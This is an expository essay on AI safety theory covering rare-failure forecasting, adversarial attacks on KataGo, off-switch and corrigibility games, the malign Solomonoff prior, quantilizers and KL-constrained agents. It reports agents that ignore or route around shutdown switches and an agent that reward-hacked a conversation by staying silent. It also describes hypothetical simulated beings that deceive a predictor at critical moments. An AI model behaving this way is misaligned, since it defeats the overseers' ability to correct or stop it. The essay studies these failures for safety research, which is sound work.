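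Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively, on questions where no test had yet produced a probability above one half, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

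The forecasts also rest on only ten scores, so an unlucky test set can make them inaccurate, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Most importantly, the method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. It might use ordinary games of Go to estimate how often KataGo misjudges a ring that forms by accident, but not how often it would lose to someone who builds one on purpose.

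Jones and colleagues discuss deliberately searching for bad behaviour as an alternative. Such a search can find failures so rare that they would never occur in use, but it can also miss failures by looking in the wrong place. The Go experiments illustrate the second problem, since nine rounds of training against adversaries did not prepare KataGo for the next adversary.

The test environment can also differ from what its designers assume. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six in which models reached the real systems of three organisations, because a misconfiguration had left internet access open when the models had been told there was none. I read this as a case where an assumption of isolation held in most set-ups and failed in a few, although the figure of six covers only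 the intrusions, not every run in which the assumption was false.

### From trained networks to idealised agents

KataGo's defeats do not show that AIXI would lose in the same way. Go is a finite game with computable rules, so a planner that knew the rules and had unlimited computing power could play it perfectly. KataGo misjudges rings because its network, limited by its training and computation, only approximates the true value of a position.

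KataGo's network also stays fixed during play, so it can lose the same way a thousand times. A forecaster that gives KataGo a 99 per cent chance of winning before each of 1,000 losses has a total log loss of about 6,640 bits. If a Solomonoff mixture gives a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the hypothesis that KataGo always loses to this opponent, the dominance bound limits its total log loss over the same games to 100 bits, so it must soon assign a high probability to defeat. This protects an ideal learner from repeating a mistake for ever, but not from the first few losses. Tseng and colleagues likewise suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

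The experiments are more informative about attempts to approximate an ideal design. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to play that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training resembles those procedures and produced superhuman play, but opponents could still exploit it. I think a practical approximation of AIXI could likewise lack properties that have been proved for AIXI itself.

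Gilmer and colleagues' bound applies more directly, because it is about sets of points, whatever kind of system makes the errors. If an agent's situations were spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, an exception region covering 1 per cent of them would be close to almost all the others, even for an ideal agent. But the situations an agent meets are not spread evenly. Dai's sealed box is in one shop in one town, and an agent elsewhere may need many deliberate actions to reach it.

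## When can rare failures be tolerated?

Some AI researchers argue that a design only needs to be approximately right if each mistake is small and people can correct it. For example, when the Go program KataGo loses to a ring attack, the only harm is a lost game, which its developer can use to train it. But an AI's mistake at a power station could do damage that no later training would repair. Other researchers argue that a design for a powerful agent should stay safe even if some of the assumptions behind it are false.

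### Mistakes that are small and correctable

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system handles new situations badly, retraining on them improves its behaviour before the losses become serious, so its designers don't have to foresee every difficult case. In a high-stakes situation, a few bad decisions can do irreversible harm.

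Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the total value people expect, assuming the system behaves well from then on. Let *k* be the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. Over *T* decisions, Christiano's goal is for the system to lose no more than a constant times

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

compared with one that always acts as people want. Suppose a decision can lose at most $1 and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. Ignoring the constant, the formula allows a loss of $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents each. Over 100 million decisions it allows $1 million, or 1 cent each. But if a single decision could destroy a plant worth $1 million, the formula would allow the loss of a million plants over those 100 million decisions.

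Christiano's argument splits the total loss into one term for each decision, then relies on training to shrink the terms. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, has a proven limit on total loss when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), even if an opponent chooses the inputs. Christiano admits that he has no proof for neural networks, whose loss functions are not convex, but he expects similar behaviour and says the experiments he knows of broadly agree. The argument also assumes that people can measure how good each decision was. It compares the system only with the best one that training can find, so the losses continue if training cannot find a system that handles the exceptions well.

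Payment companies already tolerate rare failures. A comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes firms for which fraud is a small share of yearly costs. Losses 100 times higher would ruin them, but they think this unlikely, so they skip the more elaborate precautions their security experts recommend. The commenter had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy and found that even successful companies were rather bad at preventing fraud.

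Low-stakes decisions can still add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can gradually deteriorate without any single decision alarming them.

Since ρ is the largest possible loss from a decision, one irreversible decision among a billion harmless ones makes the whole problem high-stakes. Christiano's definition of low stakes requires, for example, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. AI systems might meet this requirement in nearly every situation but not in a few, and a planner might have a reason to look for the exceptions.

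### Assumptions that a strong optimiser can break

Scott Garrabrant proposed judging AI designs by their robustness to scale, and *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought* (2022) discusses the three kinds he distinguished. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being weak. To check this, designers can ask what would happen if the AI fully maximised its objective. The agent with 1,000 doors fails the check because maximising leads it to the bad door.

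A design is robust to scaling down if it doesn't depend on the AI being nearly perfect. Suppose an AI decides what to do using a chain of 100 predicted human judgements. If each prediction is right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all 100 are right only 37 per cent of the time. Garrabrant's remaining test concerns the relative strength of a system's parts. If the part that proposes plans becomes much stronger than the part that checks them, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. He accepts that developers may have to build something that fails these tests, but thinks they should at least know that it fails.

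Yudkowsky makes a similar case from computer security in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A program that reads one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one. Yudkowsky adds that the danger comes from the optimisation, whether or not there is an enemy. An agent's own search for reward can therefore be enough to find a rare failure.

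Yudkowsky's main example is a file of passwords. A programmer who worries about theft might encrypt the file and hide the key somewhere else, but the computer can still recover the passwords, so a clever enough intruder may be able to as well. A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check but not reverse. The system then no longer depends on nobody being able to read the file. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that might improve itself overnight. Its designers should make it suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked the result, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it can improve.

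On this view, even a harmless failure matters. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole. A crash may do no damage, but it shows that some belief about how the code works is false, and the argument that the system is safe may also rely on that belief.

One argument for tolerating rare failures is that every design needs assumptions. Dai makes the same point for learners with an argument about formal priors. Yudkowsky concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one, and that hashing does not help a user whose password is "password". Too much attention to unlikely disasters also does harm. For example, a payment company that waited until fraud was impossible would never open. Bruce Schneier, the security expert from whom Yudkowsky takes the phrase "security mindset", warned in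 *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) that worst-case thinking produces its own kind of blindness.

But payment companies have years of data on fraud, and one fraudulent payment cannot bankrupt them. Yudkowsky's demands are strictest for systems so new that their designers have to invent their own best practices. Both positions are compatible with a steady loss to fraud. They differ on agents capable enough to find a high-stakes decision that their designers missed.

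### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails independently with probability *p* on each decision. It passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the system would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test.

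After a million clean tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3 in a million. A system that makes ten million decisions a day could therefore fail about 30 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a year at that volume would take about 11 billion clean tests. A single failure in a million tests would raise the limit from 3 to about 4.7 in a million. A best guess would be lower than the limit. Laplace's rule, for example, gives a failure rate of about one in a million after a million clean tests, or 10 failures a day.

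Thirty failures a day are tolerable if each costs a dollar, but not if each could kill someone. The 3/*n* rule, like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, assumes that the tests resemble real use.

This assumption fails when the agent or an opponent chooses the situations. Let *f*(*s*) be the chance that the system fails in situation *s*, and let *d*(*s*) be how often that situation comes up. The overall failure rate is

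$$p=\sum_s d(s)\,f(s)$$

If a system passes all *n* tests, the limit of 3/*n* on its probability of failure holds only if situations are as common in real use as in the tests. If some are up to *c* times as common in real use, the limit rises to 3*c*/*n*. With a million tests and *c* = 10, the limit is 30 in a million, which is still useful. With *c* = 1,000,000, it is 3, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

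In Yudkowsky's example, a random input has about a 10⁻²³⁰⁰ chance of being bad, but an attacker who finds a bad input can submit it every time. No feasible number of random tests would help. If the agent can also tell a test from real use, it may face situations in real use that never occurred in testing, in which case *c* is infinite.

### Errors that come at the worst moment

A learner with a proven limit on its total errors might seem safer than one with only a clean record. The dominance bound gives Solomonoff's mixture such a limit, but doesn't control when the errors occur. Christiano has argued that they could come at exactly the wrong time, because some programs in the mixture simulate beings with goals of their own. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020):

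1. Solomonoff's prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates a whole universe can have a high weight.
2. In some simple universes, intelligent life evolves and gradually takes control of its surroundings.
3. These beings may work out that people elsewhere use Solomonoff's prior to make decisions. They can then influence the forecasts by controlling whatever part of their universe a short program would read as its output.
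4. They reproduce the data that the predictor sees, so the program that simulates them gains weight. When an important decision comes, they change the output to suit their own goals.

Xu estimates that about 16 bytes could specify such a universe, based on the Game of Life, a very simple grid world in which complex patterns can develop, though he allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks the observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, so specifying the simulated universe could take relatively little extra information.

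The beings also have an advantage over an ordinary hypothesis because they can concentrate on the predictors they are most likely to influence. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. By ignoring everything else, the beings would gain an advantage of a factor of a billion to a trillion, or about 30 to 40 bits.

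The dominance bound doesn't prevent this. Suppose the malign programs hold 99.9 per cent of the mixture's weight when the decision comes, and all of them make the same false forecast with certainty. The remaining programs predict correctly, so the mixture gives the truth a probability of 0.1 per cent and loses about 10 bits, which is well within a bound of a few hundred bits. The malign programs then lose their weight, but only after the decision has been made using their forecast.

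Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) led to a debate. One commenter proposed limiting the length and running time of the programs, which makes the mixture computable and still bounds its total error. Another replied that a program with goals could stay well within the bound and choose when to make its false forecasts, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bound could rule this out. The 10-bit example suggests that the bound alone can't.

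One objection to the argument is that a program that predicts well and then switches needs extra instructions for the switch. Xu replies that it doesn't, because the switch follows from the goals of the simulated beings, much as the blank camera followed from the simulated physics in the anvil example.

Other critics object that the beings would have to simulate other universes in enough detail to know who is using the prior and for what. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that understanding the prior well enough to control it would have to take less computing power than using it. A reply there says that such differences in computing power are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. Beings with different goals might also cancel out each other's influence, although Xu points out that the simplest universe could outweigh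 the rest, since weight falls exponentially with program length.

Wyeth had been sceptical but partly changed his mind. An honest program must describe our universe and also specify where in it the data come from, which could in principle be a dust cloud or the inside of a star. A civilisation that simulates only decision makers gets most of this information without having to specify it. People would also favour places where someone might build a predictor, but Solomonoff's prior does not, because it has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer.

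The argument that the prior is malign requires a simple universe where life evolves fairly early, has a lot of computing power, cares about influencing other universes and can coordinate with any rivals. Wyeth also notes that moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering, though this could take many years. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

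The problem may not be specific to Solomonoff's prior. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the case for malignity depends little on Solomonoff induction. A penalty on running time might make it harder for simulated civilisations to compete, but Xu doubts that it would exclude them completely. The claim that such programs would dominate a predictor is speculative, because it relies on guesses about the motives of beings in other universes. The weakness in the bound does not depend on those guesses, since any heavily weighted hypothesis that is right except at critical moments could do the same damage.

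### An off-switch that depends on the model

People could stop more mistakes from becoming disasters if they could always switch an agent off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that an agent may want to leave its off-switch working if it is uncertain about what people want. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The action is worth *U* to the human, who knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. A rational human allows the action only if *U* is at least zero, so the robot's incentive to wait is

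$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\;\ge\;0$$

For example, if *U* is 10 with a probability of 90 per cent and −50 otherwise, acting at once has an expected value of 4 and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 9, because the human will stop the action in the bad case. If the robot is certain about *U*, it gains nothing by waiting, and it prefers not to wait if the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

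The theorem assumes that the robot's model of what the human might want is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when that model is wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to help a human while learning what the human wants. In Carey's games, only the human knows a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action yields 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe action always yields 1. The human advises the robot, which assumes that the advice is almost always right.

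In 10 per cent of cases, the agent has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it believes that the risky action pays 2 + 52θ. Either way, this is more than 1, and the agent takes the risky action whatever the human says. With the best advice, and with *q* for the chance of the error, the human's expected reward is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\big[(1-q)\cdot 1+q\cdot(-50)\big]=1.5-25.5\,q$$

At *q* = 10 per cent this is −1.05, so the human would do better not to use the agent, even though the disaster occurs in only 5 per cent of cases. The error would be tolerable if its probability were below about 6 per cent. If the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50, the probability would have to be below about 0.06 per cent.

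Carey then added an off-switch that the human can use after the agent has chosen the risky action but before the harm occurs. He tried several versions, all with the same 10 per cent chance of a sign error:

| Version of the off-switch | What the faulty agent does | Can the human expect to gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | ignores the order | no |
| The agent always obeys | shuts down | yes, 0.9 |
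| It always obeys but can go around the switch | goes around | no |
| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as does a correct agent | no, exactly 0 |
| It gets compensation for shutting down, and going around costs a little | shuts down | yes, 0.9 |
| It gets the same compensation, and going around pays a little | goes around | no |

The 0.9 comes from advising the safe action and then ordering a shutdown. A correct agent follows the first piece of advice and earns 1. A faulty agent takes the risky action, reaches the switch and shuts down for a reward of 0. In the last two rows, the compensation equals the reward the agent would expect if it carried on from the switch. Carey points out that a detour might well earn the agent a little reward, since it could find another use for the switch's parts or computing resources.

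Designers could instead compensate the agent so precisely that it is always indifferent between shutting down and avoiding the switch. But then its preferences don't determine which it does. If it breaks ties by deferring to the human, it defers whenever shutdown is possible, and there is little point in giving it any autonomy.

The original theorem fails here because the agent can learn only about θ from the human's advice, and no value of θ makes the risky action look bad to the faulty agent. An order to stop therefore gives it no reason to stop. A Bayesian learner has the same problem when the truth is outside its hypothesis class. In this case, the class lacks the hypothesis that would justify obeying the human.

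Testing may not reveal the fault. One proposal is for the agent to obey the human for a trial period, then act on its own judgement only if its model predicted the human's choices well. Carey describes an agent whose model treats two actions as the same, although one is better. The human always chooses the better action, and the agent's predictions count as correct because its model doesn't distinguish between the two. After a perfect trial, the agent always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the agent would pass the trial and then ignore every order to shut down.

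Carey concludes that an off-switch should not depend on the rest of the system being free of critical errors. He suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the agent even if the agent's reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module, and preferably a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a system was feasible. Six years later, *Human Control* (2023) reported that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept corrections across plausible toy examples.

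## Which designs limit the harm from cases their assumptions miss?

An off-switch limits the harm after an agent has started to go wrong. Other designs change how the agent chooses its actions, so that an error in its model or goal does less damage. One picks at random among good plans instead of taking the best, and another keeps the agent close to a trusted policy. A third has the agent plan for the worst and ask a mentor for help, and a fourth uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. None of these designs needs a model that is right everywhere, but each relies on a new assumption that may also fail.

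### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximiser. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether this causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the trades a human might make. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

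This makes each of the remaining actions 1/*q* times as likely as before and rules out the rest. For any cost *c* that is never negative, even one that the designers have not thought of,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

In the example with 1,000 doors, suppose the base distribution is a random choice and *q* is 0.01. The quantilizer keeps ten doors, the bad one and nine ordinary ones, so its chance of opening the bad door rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.55, which is much better than the maximiser's −100 but worse than the 0.40 from choosing at random. Ranking the doors brings no benefit to offset this harm, because the ordinary doors all give the same reward.

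Quantilizing helps when the top fraction contains many good actions and harmful ones are much rarer than *q*. If only one door in a million were bad, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would open a bad door once in 10,000 tries and lose about 0.01 on average.

The same argument works for whole plans. If the base policy enters the exception region with probability *p*, the quantilizer enters it with probability at most *p*/*q*. A region that is rare in people's behaviour therefore stays fairly rare in the agent's, which is not true of a maximiser. But this bound holds only if the agent chooses its whole plan at once. If it quantilizes each of ten steps separately with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times more likely than under the base policy.

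Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best method if the designers know only that the base distribution's expected harm is below some limit. The main objection is that hard tasks may need a very small *q*. If one human plan in a billion would succeed, *q* has to be about a billionth, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the harm that people would cause. MIRI also notes that the agent might delegate its task to a maximiser. The guarantee still applies, but the base distribution's expected harm must then include the small chance that a person would do the same.

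The guarantee also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose half of the base actions accidentally do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm, so the average effect is zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half and do 1,000 units of harm every time. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the base distribution's expected cost, counting only the harm, is 500, and the guarantee allows twice that when *q* = 0.5.

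A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw *N* actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest estimate. This makes no action more than *N* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With 100 doors drawn at random, the bad door is among them 9.5 per cent of the time. Drawing a billion plans is much less practical. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, an AI research organisation.

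### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers of language models more often limit the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy and a base policy. This can be measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is about 4.6 nats from its base policy, because it makes every action it keeps 100 times more likely, and ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

However, a divergence limit of 4.6 nats gives much weaker protection than the quantilizer. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance under the base policy. The quantilizer can raise this to at most one in 10,000, but another policy within the same limit can raise it to about 38 per cent by concentrating nearly all of its divergence on that event. With 1,000 doors, a limit of 6.9 nats lets the agent open the bad door every time.

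If the base policy gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, no policy at a finite divergence can produce it. If the base were a trusted person who never does certain things, this would rule those things out. In practice, the base is usually a model trained to imitate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a model may not keep the agent close to the people it imitates.

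Suppose a trusted person never opens the bad door, but the imitator has too little data to rule out that the person would, and so opens it once in 1,000 times. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is nearly perfect by the measure used in training. An agent that always opens the bad door has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

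Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an imitator that uses Solomonoff's mixture ξ. Let *U* be the agent's utility function, and let *E* be an event that has never happened before. When *E* occurs after a history *x*, then for any value *v* below the highest achievable, some policy π has an expected utility above *v* and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(x)\big)+d\quad\text{bits}$$

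where *K* is the length of the shortest program for each item and *d* is a constant. The proof has four steps:

1. For every program that might describe the trusted person, there is another that behaves identically until *E* happens, then searches for a policy with a value above *v* and follows it.
2. The second program needs only a fixed number of extra bits, Δ, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
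3. Before *E* happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of training data changes their relative weights.
4. When *E* happens, the mixture therefore gives the reward-seeking policy a share of at least about 2^(−Δ). An agent can switch to that policy at a cost of at most Δ bits.

The agent uses up these Δ bits only once, so if Δ is 20, a lifetime limit of 20 bits allows it to pursue reward from then on, even if the trusted person would never have acted that way. The mixture has to give this behaviour some probability because there is no evidence about what the person would do after *E*.

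More training data helps very little. As the record grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so *K*(*E*) rises and the designers can loosen the limit slightly. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

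Total variation distance would be a worse limit than KL divergence. With a limit of 0.1, the agent could move 10 per cent of its probability to the bad door, even if the base policy were the trusted person and never opened it. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed objective.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

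Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The base policy was also Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues found that a fixed penalty for each token was either too weak to restrain the agent or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy whose total divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

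With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so a long silent exchange accumulates many moderate rewards. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it did the same thing less consistently.

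A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an event with about a one in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent when a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you," so the agent was probably much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. When they used GPT-3.5 to compare transcripts, it rated the unmodified Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

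In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty lines were about as common as before for the 10-nat agents and more common for the 20-nat agents. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore constrain the agent only weakly, because the agent needs to use budget for the change only once.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour to which an imitator still gives some probability, while diverging little from the imitator. It does not confirm that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple, which is another step in the argument, because silence is simple anyway. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training process were too weak to test the theorem directly. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

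*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proposes changing the imitator so that it keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 20, 5 and 0 per cent, the imitator gives it 0. The action probabilities then add up to less than 100 per cent, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

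If the true description of the person is in the set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent then diverges from the person no more than it diverges from the imitator, so any limit the designers set on its divergence from the imitator also holds for the person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that when the true description stays in the set, the imitator's divergence from the person over *t* steps grows no faster than *t*^(2/3), so the average per step tends to zero. The sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help is also finite. If that sum is *S*, the probability of asking is 10 per cent or more on at most 1,000*S* steps.

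This repair assumes realizability, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the trusted person's policy. The agent also can't act when the plausible models disagree about everything, and staying close to a person limits how far it can surpass them. Cohen and colleagues do not know how to approximate the design in practice. They suggest using several trained models as the plausible set, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same thing.

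### Planning for the worst and asking a mentor

A related design applies pessimism to the agent's model of the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that ranks its hypotheses by current weight and keeps the most likely ones until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy whose value is highest in the worst of them:

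$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

Suppose an agent has three hypotheses with weights of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. Its usual routine is worth 0.5 under all of them. Pressing a new button is worth 1 under the first two and 0 under the third. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two hypotheses and presses the button, but with β = 0.99 it considers all three and keeps to its routine.

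Such an agent explores very little, so it has a mentor, who may be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's estimated value is 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the agent defers to the mentor 20 per cent of the time. It always defers if its worst-case value is zero.

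The safety theorem concerns any event *E* that a program can recognise from the history within certain limits on time and memory. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be an environment that matches μ until *E* happens and then pays nothing for ever. If *w*(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E, then

$$P\big(\text{the agent never causes }E\text{ for the first time}\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

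Until *E* happens, μ_E predicts everything as well as the true environment μ does, so its weight relative to μ never falls. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the hypotheses the agent considers, and any action that would cause *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action or asks the mentor. The designers don't need to describe or even think of the catastrophe, because the hypothesis class already contains a hypothesis like μ_E for every such event.

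Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same kind of imaginary punishment to trap an agent in a bad routine. Cohen and Hutter's agent can escape such a routine because its mentor may do something new and show that it is harmless. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's, and that the agent's probability of asking for help tends to zero.

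The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If μ's prior weight is 2⁻³⁰ and the warning adds 20 bits, *w*(μ_E) is 2⁻⁵⁰. To keep the probability of failure below 1 per cent, the agent can ignore at most about one part in 10¹⁷ of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with much more weight on the truth. If this raises μ's weight to one half, the agent can ignore about five parts in a billion.

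The design's performance guarantees hold only in the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes to match the mentor. According to the paper, regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps, where a single wrong action ruins everything that follows. The design is also intractable except with very simple hypothesis classes.

The theorem covers only events that the agent causes by its own action. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time, so an observer comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one will become 99 per cent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. The mentor alone would be unlikely to cause this, so the theorem implies that, when the agent is very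 pessimistic, the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. An agent could likewise bring a plant close to an accident and leave the last, ordinary-looking step to a mentor who doesn't see the danger.

The proof also requires the hypothesis class to contain the true environment. In this realizable case, the probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to 1/*c* of its prior value is at most 1/*c*, so warnings based on that environment continue to count. If the world contains a device like Dai's sealed box and the class contains only computable environments, every hypothesis may eventually fail. The warnings based on those hypotheses then lose their weight too, and the theorem no longer applies.

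### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism is meant to work without a fully correct hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor set out its foundations in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, part of a newer introduction to the subject, argues that in realistic cases the true environment lies outside the hypothesis class, because the real world is so complex to compute.

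Instead of a single probability distribution for what follows an action *a*, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis *M* gives a set of distributions *M*(*a*), and says only that the true one is somewhere in the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities. The agent chooses the action with the best guaranteed reward:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$$

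*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, perhaps an adversary, chooses new probabilities within these ranges every round. The rule picks the second arm because it guarantees an average of 0.4, while the first guarantees only 0.3. If the first arm pays 0.7 on average and the second 0.4, the agent earns 0.3 less per round than it would have from the first arm. An agent that always picks the first arm could earn up to 0.5 less per round than it would have from the second.

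A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the possible probabilities. Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agent priors that put all the probability on one extreme case, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling the second arm however much reward the first arm has given, because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive.

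This kind of hypothesis suits a world that follows regular laws in most places. A hypothesis can state the ordinary laws of physics for everything outside the shop with Dai's box and allow anything inside. It is true if those laws hold outside, even though no program could predict the box. Similarly, for a sequence whose odd bits are arbitrary, a hypothesis can state only that each even bit copies the one before it. In the example with 1,000 doors, a hypothesis might say that 999 doors pay 0.5 and that the last pays anything from −100 to 1. The agent then opens one of the 999 doors and, at worst, misses the extra 0.5 that the last door might have paid.

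Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that most earlier ways of allowing for misspecification require a model to be nearly right everywhere, but realistic models often fail outside certain regions. In their example, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to describe fairly well how objects move, but how people behave may depend on their past dealings with the robot in ways it can't predict. The robot can use a set of distributions to describe the people and still keep a precise model of the objects.

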